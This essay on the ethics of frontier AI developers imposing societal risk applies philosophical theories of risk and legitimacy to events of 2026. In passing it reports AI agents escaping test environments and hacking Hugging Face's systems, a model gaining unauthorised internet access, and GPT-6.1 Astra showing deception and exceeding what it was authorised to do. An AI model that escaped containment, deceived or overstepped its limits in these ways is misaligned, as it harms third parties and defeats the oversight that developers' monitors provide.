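# Should frontier AI developers owe public reasons for decisions that impose societal risk?

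## The decisions at issue and what counts as giving reasons

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, do research and operate a computer with little supervision. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, lists nine developers whose written safety policies set capability thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into well-defended computer systems, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI made the decisions that drew the most attention in late 2026. Both are private companies in the sense that their leaders hold no public office, although Anthropic's shares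 have traded on the stock market since 19 November, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The people who run frontier AI companies say openly that their products could do very large harm. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to twelve months, a badly behaved group of AI agents might be able to hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a societal risk, meaning a chance of serious harm to large numbers of people, most of whom had no part in the decision. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected the idea that AI risk has fixed odds, like a roll of dice, and argued that its size depends heavily on choices that developers and governments make. If so,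 it makes sense to ask why a company made each of its choices.

### Six kinds of decision

The first decisions at issue concern training. A developer pretrains a model on a very large body of data and then usually improves it by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. During this stage the model may already be running code and using tools, so some risk to outsiders begins long before anyone can buy the product. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. In September the company went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

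Next, a developer decides whether its own staff may use the model in their work. This is called internal deployment, and a model can stay at that stage without reaching customers. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) that OpenAI first tests whether a model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees can then use it with access to the internet and company systems. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation (roughly, a test of whether the model acts as its developers intend) that can block internal use.

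An incident in July 2026 showed that these early decisions can harm outsiders. OpenAI agents left the environment in which the company was testing their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for others and had no part in the test. Nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Amodei noted that no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

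Public officials also responded to the incident. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the British minister for AI whether developers' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. California officials held that the incident fell below the reporting threshold in the state's AI safety law, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. EconoTimes reported that by November the state was suing OpenAI, alleging that agents had escaped testing environments in at least 80 incidents.

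Release to customers is the decision most people think of, and the stakes can be high, as they were with OpenAI's Astra model. In August the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical hacking ability (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). After more tests, it concluded that Astra did. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company delayed parts of the development and release while it strengthened its protections.

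Publishing a model's weights is a more drastic form of release. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model on their own machines. A company can withdraw a model that it hosts itself, but it can't take back weights it has published. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave that as the reason for delaying the company's open model, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," according to Samaa TV.

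The other two decisions are easier to miss because neither releases a new product. A company can change a safety threshold or the safeguards attached to it, which alters many later decisions at once. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this statement drew criticism. Anthropic, by contrast, raised its requirements for training in late 2026.

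A company can also resume work after an incident, which exposes people to the risk again. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely restart. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and in mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold. According to EconoTimes, a second pause from 20 September to 1 October covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, after monitors caught a research model gaining limited internet access. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic paused training too, and that both companies arranged for METR to review their incidents.

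### Three decisions from late 2026

On Monday 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed this later that day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within authorised limits and one of reporting its own actions. The public therefore learned the reasons only after the decision had been made and a newspaper had broken the story, and we don't know whether OpenAI would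 have volunteered them.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The announcement was part of a long essay that also proposed legislation and outside evaluators embedded in AI companies. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his paragraph on the delay, which describes two decisions. Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time. It "therefore" postponed the training run, mainly to improve the security around the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical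 staff from work on advancing its models to projects that include alignment.

Here too the reason came after the decision, though it is unclear how long after. An Anthropic spokesperson had already mentioned pretraining delays to a reporter six days before the essay appeared. The reason came before the next decision, however, which is whether to start the run in January. According to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security falls short by then.

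The third case is a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which has announced an outcome. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal discussions. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some people therefore want to keep frontier models for internal deployment only, while others want to stop training new ones.

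In this case, unlike in the other two, reasons reached the public before any decision was announced. But they came from anonymous insiders, some of whom told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The companies replied only briefly. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. Meanwhile, the companies still use unreleased models internally. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Internal use exposes outsiders to whatever risk these models carry, even if a company never settles the debate.

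### Disclosure, explanation, justification and consent

Suppose a developer is about to let its staff use a new model, and someone outside the company asks about it. The developer could reply with various statements that might all pass for "giving reasons", though some explain much less than others.

A company that says "We tested the model" is disclosing a fact, but it may not explain why that fact supports its decision. Disclosure can run to hundreds of pages of test results without showing readers why the company went ahead.

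An explanation tells people what the decision-maker learned and what moved it to act. "The tests found X" is an explanation, at least when a company offers it in answer to the question "why did you do this?" Suppose, to use an invented figure, the tests found that the model strayed from its assigned task in three of every hundred trials. Outsiders then know what the company knew, but the company has not claimed that this rate is tolerable. An explanation can be complete and honest even when the decision is indefensible. For example, a company might truthfully say, "We released it because a rival was about to."

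A company justifies a decision when it claims that the decision was right, or at least permissible, and says why. A justification has the form "X is acceptable because Y." Y might be a safeguard, such as monitors that stop a misbehaving model before it reaches the internet. It might also be a benefit, or the claim that holding back would only let a less careful rival do it first. Outsiders can then dispute the reason by asking, for example, whether the monitors work, or who benefits and whether they are the same people who bear the risk.

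Engineers in other dangerous industries already write documents of this kind, called safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler et al., 2024) describes a safety case as a report that makes an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe enough" in the setting where it will be used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the phrase "acceptably safe". Test results alone cannot establish that a system is safe enough or acceptably safe, because someone also has to set the standard and defend it. OpenAI treats safety cases for training as an "aspirational north star", and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

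"You agreed to this" is a claim of consent. Unlike the other three, it is not something the company can make true by what it says, because only the people exposed to the risk can consent. A customer who accepts terms of service has perhaps agreed to something, but Hugging Face had not agreed to be the target of OpenAI's agents, and most of the people a large failure would harm have no contract with any developer.

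The companies seem to recognise the gap. Amodei wrote that "society must have a say" in how people use the technology. In June OpenAI argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately decide the rules and accountability mechanisms, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Both statements point towards collective authorisation through politics, which is different from each person's agreement. Neither statement reports that anyone has yet given that authorisation.

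Of the four answers, only the justification is a public reason, and only if the company states it openly and in a form that outsiders can assess. A safety case kept in a company's files justifies the decision only to the people who can read them. A weak argument still counts if it is stated openly, because people can see that it is weak. This notion of public reason is much looser than that of the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that citizens should justify basic political decisions to one another in terms that all could reasonably accept.

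The difference between explanation and justification is easy to miss in the cases from late 2026 because both announced decisions were decisions to hold back. When a company says that it shelved a model because the model deceived people, nobody asks for Y, because the step from the deception to the shelving seems too obvious to need stating. When a company decides to go ahead, the justification depends almost entirely on Y. Jain's phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" implies that a bar exists, but outsiders cannot tell from one model's failure where the bar is or why OpenAI put it there. They would need to know both to judge the release of the next model.

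Amodei's second essay comes closer, because it also defends continuing AI development. Amodei argues that stopping is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. Critics can attack each of these reasons. The delay is harder to assess. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether there was any way to know it was real, since Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be moving its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake delay. That may be right, but outsiders would then have to rely on someone inside the company to check the stated reason.

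The public has less information about the reasons for internal deployment. In replying to Mills, the Anthropic spokesperson ruled out one possible reason, that a model is safe so long as it stays inside the company, but offered no other.

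## Why imposing a risk on others calls for justification

A developer that offers no reason for letting its staff use a new model might reply that it has harmed nobody and so has nothing to justify. This reply needs an answer because nearly everything people do puts somebody at some risk, including driving to work and heating a house with coal. If everyone had a flat right against being put at risk, these acts would all be wrong and ordinary life would stop. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm, 2016) examines this difficulty. But without any such right, a stranger would have no complaint against a man who played Russian roulette with her head, provided the chamber turned out to be empty.

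A standard for imposing risk on others has to apply before anyone knows the outcome. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines an engineer who lets a heavy load cross a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. The bridge holds. If only outcomes matter, the engineer acted rightly, but nobody could have known that when the decision had to be made. Anthropic likewise has to decide whether to start a training run before anyone knows how it will turn out. The standard it uses also has to permit driving while forbidding Russian roulette.

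### Thresholds and payments

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick looked for such a standard. He considered forbidding any act for which the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity exceeds a fixed value, but he could not find a principled place to set that value. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so the tradition offers no minimum harm from which to derive a minimum risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, for example, a threshold of one penny would forbid any act with more than a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a death.

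Nozick also asked why a society shouldn't permit any act as long as the person who does it pays for the damage. Imagine that someone tells you, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I'll give you $2,000." Even if $2,000 fully makes up for a broken arm, you would probably spend the month afraid. So would everyone else who knew the rules allowed this, and most of them would receive nothing for their fear because nobody would break their arms. Nozick concluded that the public has a legitimate interest in preventing acts that people fear even when they expect full compensation. His second objection was that if I take something and pay you just enough to leave you no worse off, I keep the whole gain from the exchange, whereas you might have bargained for a share if I had asked first.

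Sometimes, though, nobody can ask for consent first, because the person at risk may be impossible to identify or asking everyone may take more effort than the act is worth. Nozick was willing to allow some of these acts for the sake of their benefits. He noted that mining and running trains can endanger a passer-by as much as Russian roulette played with enough chambers, yet a society might permit mining because it is valuable. But he thought that telling people to act only when the benefits are "great enough" was of little help without some social mechanism for deciding when they are. A developer that weighs the benefits of its own model against the danger to strangers is deciding for itself whether those benefits are great enough.

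### A fair system of risk-taking

Hansson begins with a right not to be exposed to risk through other people's actions and asks what can override it. He rejects risk analysts' usual answer, that the total benefits must exceed the total risks, because it allows one person's gain to offset another person's danger.

One of Hansson's examples is a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will then have a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and venting means ten, so a manager who wants to minimise expected deaths will send him. But Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because it would be unfair to put nearly all the danger on one man.

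Requiring every risk to benefit the person who bears it would forbid far too much, since you gain nothing from most strangers' car journeys. Hansson instead looks at the whole pattern of risks. You may drive past my house because I may drive past yours. The risks need not be alike, as when each of us lives beside a factory whose products the other uses.

Hansson also requires fairness, because a society could give all its dangerous jobs to one class and still leave that class slightly better off than with no society at all. In his view, people may expose someone to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

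A farmer in Malawi who never uses a developer's product would still suffer if AI caused a worldwide catastrophe. The developer needs a reason for exposing this farmer to that risk, and the prospect that AI will cure diseases somewhere isn't enough. The reason might be that the cures will reach Malawi too, and an outsider could check whether anyone has arranged for that.

Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and a clever company could exploit its vagueness by saying that the relevant "system" is all of modern technology, from which almost everyone alive has gained something. Nozick noticed a similar trick, in which someone defends Russian roulette as a more dangerous way of "having fun", which everybody is allowed to do. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek makes a respectable version of the argument in *Imposing Risk* (2017). He says that Amish farmers reject modern transport but take other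 risks with a similar balance of danger and benefit, so they can't reasonably object to all such risks. Simons, reviewing the book in *The Morality of Risking* (2018), worries that this brings back the aggregation across people that Oberdiek meant to avoid. Defining the system narrowly seems safer for frontier AI, since few activities resemble it.

### Whether risk wrongs people who come to no harm

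Oberdiek's main claim is that imposing a risk can wrong someone even if no harm follows and the person never finds out. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, gives the example of Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who doesn't notice. On several plausible accounts, Beth wrongs Adam. Oberdiek argues that she does so by taking away some of his safe options, just as someone who sets a trap on a path makes stepping there an unacceptable option, whether or not anyone does.

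Critics doubt the explanation. An earlier review on the legal website Jotwell questioned whether a risk reduces a victim's autonomy if the victim is unaware of it. Simons imagines a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any time, and nothing the patient chooses to do will change the likelihood. The surgeon has done something terrible, but hasn't made any option less safe than the others. The trouble seems to be the danger of dying rather than the loss of choices.

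Despite these objections, Beth still acts wrongly, because she has no good reason to endanger Adam, whatever best explains the wrong. If so, a developer cannot defend a risky decision only by pointing out that no harm resulted. And if the wrong consists in taking the risk, the developer has already committed it when it starts the training run.

### Justifying a principle to each person

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is the most developed theory of what people could reasonably object to. It holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that someone could reasonably reject. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* describes morality more simply as a matter of what we can justify to the people our actions affect. Scanlon compares objections one person at a time and does not add them up. A million mild headaches therefore cannot outweigh one death, because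 nobody with a headache has as strong an objection as the person who would die.

Risk makes it unclear which objections to compare. Ex ante contractualists consider each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, while ex post contractualists consider the harms people will actually suffer. The philosopher Johann Frick showed how much these views can differ by imagining a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. A second, the chancy vaccine, gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of death. A third, the selective vaccine, completely protects 999,000 children but will certainly fail the other 1,000, whom doctors can already identify by their genes.

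The chancy and selective vaccines each leave about 1,000 children dead. Ex ante contractualists can accept the chancy vaccine because every child has the same prospects, and a parent might well prefer a 0.1% chance of their child dying to the certainty of a paralysed leg. They reject the selective vaccine because the identified children face certain death. Ex post contractualists reject both vaccines because some children die who could have lived with a paralysed leg, and those children have a stronger objection than anyone else.

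Frick defends the ex ante verdict. One reply is that doctors who give the chancy vaccine to a million children know that some will die, and it is hard to see why not knowing their names should make this acceptable. If a sealed envelope held the names of the children whom the selective vaccine will fail, a simple ex ante view would permit giving the vaccine until somebody opened the envelope. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that this makes irrelevant information about identity morally significant. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* offers a way out by discounting an objection only for objective chance, never for ignorance. The children named in the envelope would then keep their full objection, because their fate is already settled.

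Ex ante reasoning can also endorse some alarming rules. Before the draw, everyone would benefit from a lottery that selects a few people for lethal medical experiments, if the experiments saved enough others to raise everyone's chance of survival. But after the draw, someone would have to drag a particular, protesting person into the laboratory. Frick argues that every stage of a plan must be justifiable when it happens, and that forcing this person into the experiment is not.

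The ex post view, by contrast, forbids too much. Any activity as large as air travel will eventually kill somebody, and no passenger's convenience matters as much as a death. Scanlon first held the ex post view and later moved towards the ex ante one. Suikkanen would count both the harms that people suffer and the burden of living under a risk.

Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many contractualist principles are really aggregation under another name, and that the rest would rule out all action if people applied them to everyday conduct. There is some truth in this, because when everyone faces the same risk and gets the same benefit, an ex ante contractualist will reach much the same answer as a cost-benefit analyst. But their answers differ when the risks and benefits fall on different people, as they may when a company earns the revenue and strangers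 bear much of the danger.

### Eighty thousand expected deaths

Suppose that a developer can choose between two projects. The doomsday project has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive and otherwise hurts nobody. The scattered project gives each of the 8 billion a separate, independent 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is the same for both:

8,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 80,000

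The scattered project will kill about 80,000 people. The standard deviation is only about 283, so the total will almost certainly fall between 79,000 and 81,000. The doomsday project will almost certainly kill nobody, and the only other possible outcome is that it kills everyone.

A risk analyst who counts only expected deaths will see no difference between the doomsday project and the scattered one. One who also counts people not yet born will think the doomsday project far worse, since extinction would prevent all future lives. Hansson questions whether expected deaths should guide the choice at all. A common argument for minimising them is that, over many cases, luck evens out and fewer people die. That argument works for road safety and the scattered project, but not for a catastrophe such as nuclear war, because there is no long run over which the losses could average out. There are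 other arguments for maximising expected value, based on consistency between choices, but they are less practical.

Nozick's threshold also treats the projects alike, because each person's probability of death is the same. Hansson's requirement of a fair system does not by itself distinguish between them either, if the benefits are the same.

On the ex ante view, everyone has the same objection to both projects, a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, unless they also care about what happens to other people. That concern can strengthen the objection to either project. Someone with ten close relatives is about ten times more likely to lose at least one of them under the scattered project than under the doomsday project. But people also care whether their children, their work and humanity will outlast them, and only the doomsday project threatens all of these at once.

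The simplest ex post view gives the oddest result, because it makes the doomsday project much easier to justify than the scattered one. The scattered project will almost certainly kill people, so somebody will have a full-strength objection. The doomsday project has only a 1-in-100,000 chance of giving anyone an objection, and since contractualists don't add up complaints, the deaths of 8 billion people count for no more than the death of one. Counting the burden of risk as well, as Suikkanen proposes, would not obviously reverse this. A Rethink Priorities post reaches the related conclusion that a contractualist should put work like the Against Malaria Foundation's distribution of bed nets ahead of preventing extinction.

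Most people would find it very strange to treat a risk to all humanity as less serious than a steady toll of accidents. Contractualism explains what a developer owes each person exposed to a risk, but it seems to need another principle to explain why killing everyone would be especially bad. A project that imposes either kind of risk still needs a justification that someone facing the risk could accept.

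### When the probability is in dispute

The example is simple because the odds are given. No developer has a reliable figure for the chance that its next model will cause a catastrophe, and experts disagree widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the failure rate of a familiar component, which engineers can learn from long experience, from an expert's estimate for a new type of component. A new frontier model is more like the new type of component.

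Hansson points out that for people outside a technical field, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose a company calculates that a training run has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake and the true risk is 1 in 100. That possibility alone contributes a risk of 1 in 10,000, ten times the published figure. An outsider who distrusts the published figure therefore isn't irrational, even if the company's calculation is correct.

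The importance of a doubt also depends on the stakes. In Hansson's example, you are searching for lost ammunition, check a revolver and conclude that it is empty. If someone then points it at your head and asks to pull the trigger, you may still sensibly say no.

The theories handle disputed odds differently. Expected-value reasoning needs a probability, and any error in that number affects its conclusion. John (2014) argues in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* that ex ante contractualism gives intuitive answers in many public health cases however one interprets probability, but that it may not supply a whole ethics of risk. If a low probability weakens people's objections only when it is an objective chance, a developer may not be able to rely on its own low estimate. A finished model's weights may already largely determine whether it will harm its users, in which case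 "1 in 100,000" reflects only the company's ignorance and does not weaken those objections.

Oberdiek thinks the company should investigate as a reasonable person would and then describe the risk in its "gravest characterization". A mine owner, for example, must consider the danger to miners rather than the lower average danger to everyone in coal country. Simons asks how far this goes, since miners who are inattentive or in poor health face even graver risks. The same question arises for AI, where the gravest description anyone has offered is human extinction, and the evidence has to set some limit on how grave a description the company must use.

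It may be possible to assess a risk without giving it a numerical probability. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) links one kind of risk to what would be normal rather than what is probable. Roughly, an event is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation. After the Hugging Face break-in, it is harder for a developer to claim that an agent's escape from a test environment would be abnormal in this sense.

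### Consent, compensation and benefit

A developer that accepts all this still needs a justification, and the most straightforward would be consent. But it can't get actual consent from everyone exposed, and Hansson notes that if the law required it, each of us could veto everyone else's driving. Nozick discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Charles Fried that people would willingly join a pool in which each may impose ordinary risks on the others. This works for driving but not for frontier AI, because a nurse in Leeds cannot expose Anthropic to a comparable risk in return.

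The company could claim instead that reasonable people *would* agree. Hansson replies that nobody has shown that reasonable people would all use the same rule for deciding under uncertainty. A cautious person may look at the worst outcome and a bolder one at the average, and they could easily disagree about whether to accept a small chance of extinction in exchange for a cure for cancer.

Compensation works better for small harms. OpenAI could in principle pay Hugging Face for the cost of the July break-in. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should make developers pay for harm even when they took reasonable care, as people who blast with dynamite must. Under ordinary negligence law, a court asks whether a driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the journey was worth the danger. Similarly, it would ask whether a developer ran the standard tests, but probably not whether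 the developer should have trained the model.

Payment after the event doesn't work for large harms. Weil notes that killing a million people would bankrupt the company responsible, and that nobody could sue over human extinction. Weil proposes extra damages for near misses, based on the catastrophe that might have followed. This works only if near misses are common. If there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, the damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but only ten times that amount if there are ten.

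A company could also pay everyone exposed to a risk before imposing it, which Nozick thought fair but enormously cumbersome. If a life is again valued at $10 million, paying everyone in the world for a 1-in-100,000 risk of death would cost $100 per person, or $800 billion for a single decision.

Compensation also cannot replace justification. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should be compensated. If the practice was in everyone's interest beforehand, those it harmed seem to have no complaint. Hayenhjelm, in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, proposes a stricter rule, that it is wrong to risk more harm than anyone could realistically repair. It is doubtful whether a developer could repair the hundreds of billions of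 dollars in damage that Amodei described.

The remaining justification is expected benefit, which is the one developers actually use. It can be a good justification, especially if the benefits include protection against other dangers, such as a less careful rival. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, former OpenAI researcher Saunders accepts that AI companies will have to weigh benefits against risks, because they don't understand their systems well enough to prove them safe, but wants a wide margin. Benefits only 1.1 times the harms would not be enough, while ten times might be, provided that the company is confident it hasn't made a tenfold error. People without a stake in the result should review the calculation.

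Saunders has a reason to be cautious about leaving this to the company. While OpenAI was drafting its rules on dangerous capabilities, a senior executive asked staff, in effect, whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release a system at the most severe level of risk. Saunders and several colleagues argued that the company should commit not to release such systems unless it could reduce the risk, and OpenAI made that commitment.

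Even a benefit ten times as large as the harm may go to people other than those at risk. Theories that consider each person's claims individually require the developer to show why the people in danger should accept the risk, not just why the world as a whole should. A strict aggregationist would require only that total benefits exceed total harms. Anyone who objects to the repairman's fate in Hansson's factory example has reason to demand more, and should conclude that a developer may impose a societal risk only if it is justifiable to those exposed to it.

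A risk is justifiable if there are good enough reasons for imposing it, even if no one states them. A careful driver who passes your house exposes you to a small risk that she could justify if you asked, but she doesn't wrong you by driving on without explaining. A developer with an equally good case could claim the same right to silence, unless its position differs from the driver's in some relevant way.

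## Whether a private company must state its reasons in public

The careful driver and the developer differ in how much power they have over the people they endanger. Drivers endanger one another about equally, under traffic rules that none of them wrote, while a developer alone decides how much danger a nurse in Leeds will face. This difference suggests an argument for a duty to state reasons:

1. Anyone who imposes large risks on people without their consent has power over them.
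2. People who hold power with such high stakes must use it properly and must be entitled to use it.
3. Others can judge whether this is so only if the reasons for decisions are public.
4. Being a private company gives no exemption.

If all four claims are true, frontier AI developers owe the public reasons for decisions that impose societal risk. The argument is based heavily on the philosopher Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), which is about governments and companies that use computer systems to make decisions about people. Putting strangers at risk is different from making decisions about them, so each step needs checking.

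### Whether imposing a risk is a form of power

Lazar defines power as one-way control, in which one party can shape another's prospects, options or attitudes and the other can't do the same in return. By choosing to run the test, OpenAI decided whether outsiders would face a danger. That was a form of control even though the company didn't know what would happen and nobody there chose Hugging Face as a target.

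Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that this kind of power can amount to domination. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, someone dominates you if they can interfere with your choices whenever they like and with impunity. One of their examples is Chandler, Arizona, where residents in 2018 slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on public roads. The O'Polka family, whose ten-year-old son had a near miss with one of the cars, complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be part of a "beta test". Companies had moved their tests from California to Arizona to avoid stricter rules, and nothing obliged them to consult residents. On this account, the O'Polkas were dominated even though their son was unharmed.

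Republican political philosophers think that a slave whose master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. People who live with AI risk depend, in a much milder way, on the continued good judgement of a few executives. Anthropic may have made everyone safer when it delayed its training run, but it was free to choose otherwise.

Acting with impunity partly means not having to justify yourself to your victims or anyone else. A duty to give reasons would therefore remove some of a company's domination over others, but a company that explained itself and then did whatever it liked would keep most of its power.

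Developers have power over the people they endanger, but so do many others, and that power alone doesn't create a duty to publish reasons. Maheshwari and Nyholm think that even two drunk drivers briefly dominate each other, yet nobody expects drunk drivers to publish their reasons. Domination comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A swimming coach exposes you to some risk, but you can easily find another coach. AI companies face some checks too, since California is suing one of them. Any duty to publish reasons must depend on how high the stakes are and what standards apply to power of that size.

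### Using power properly and being entitled to it

Lazar asks three questions about power: what its holders use it for, how they use it, and who has the right to hold it. Theories of risk imposition mainly address the "what" question, since they ask whether a risk is justifiable to the people who bear it. Suppose a developer passes that test because its model will cure diseases, the cures will reach a farmer in Malawi, and the danger is tiny.

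The question of how a developer uses its power would remain. Those who use power properly do no more with it than their purpose requires, follow clear rules that people know in advance, and treat similar cases alike. Other people also need some way to challenge their decisions and ultimately to replace the decision-makers. A developer that raised a safety threshold each time a profitable model crossed it would not meet these standards, even if all its models turned out to be safe.

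The "who" question is about authority. Lazar thinks anyone who governs must get the right to do so from democratic authorisation. If a few people hold unauthorised power over everyone else, the rest risk wrongful interference, are no longer the equals of the few, and lose some control over their shared life. These problems are much smaller if the few hold power only because the rest have granted it and can take it back.

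Knowing more about AI than anyone else would not entitle AI companies to make decisions that impose societal risk, as Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) show in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*. If you are a brilliant investor and your friend spends impulsively, you would manage your friend's money better than your friend does, but that doesn't entitle you to take it over. Likewise, a parliament has reason to consult Anthropic's staff for their expertise, but it doesn't follow that they should have the last word.

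The requirement of entitlement may still seem far too demanding, because no company could open a factory if every choice with serious consequences needed a vote. Lazar accepts that the standard varies. For example, if B loves A but A doesn't love B, A has power over B but needs nobody's permission to feel as she does. Stone and Mittelstadt add that companies already hold some powers, such as hiring and firing, under laws made by a legitimate government, and need no further permission to use them. They think new authorisation is necessary when technology creates a new power or gives an existing one to someone new.

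Until recently, no private company could endanger computers across the whole internet by running a test. A developer therefore needs something, perhaps a statute or a licence, that entitles it to take this kind of risk.

A company that lacks legitimate authority to make decisions that impose societal risk isn't always obliged to stop. Stone and Mittelstadt note that South Africa's apartheid government was clearly illegitimate, yet there was an overriding reason to let it enforce the law against murder. A developer might likewise be right to continue because a more reckless one would otherwise take its place. Other people could still fairly complain that nobody had given it the right to decide.

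### Why people need to know the reasons

Lazar's publicity requirement is that any reasonably competent member of a political community must be able to work out whether its rulers have the right to govern and are doing so properly. If a state ruled wisely but its citizens could never discover how it made decisions or who made them, they couldn't hold anyone to the rules, because they wouldn't know when someone had broken them. In Lazar's view, they also couldn't be their rulers' equals, because equality depends partly on how people understand their relationships, and rulers aren't treating citizens as equals if the citizens can't tell whether they are.

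Secrecy also defeats authorisation, for much the same reasons that it defeats consent. If I agree to something without knowing what it is, my agreement counts for little. Third parties often need to know about an authorisation too. A neighbour who sees someone driving off in my car has reason to intervene, unless I have told them that I lent it. And people can't sensibly withdraw an authorisation if they don't know whether it is still in force.

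Lazar's best example is a town that decides to appoint 100 special constables who can penalise people for littering. A computer picks them at random and notifies each one privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them tells you to pick up some rubbish that you didn't drop. If the constable had real authority, the order would give you a reason to obey and bystanders a reason not to interfere. But you can't tell the constable from a busybody who has invented the title. Lazar concludes that the town failed to give its constables authority because it appointed them in secret.

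Lazar thinks the powerful owe explanations first to the whole political community, whereas many writers think they owe them chiefly to the individuals their decisions affect. When someone uses power well but without authority, the person subject to it may have no complaint. If a constable without authority makes you pick up litter, for example, perhaps you should have picked it up anyway. But everyone in the town shares the right to decide who polices it, so the constable wrongs all of them. On this view, OpenAI would still owe the rest of the public an explanation even if it paid Hugging Face for the damage and explained everything to Hugging Face's managers in private.

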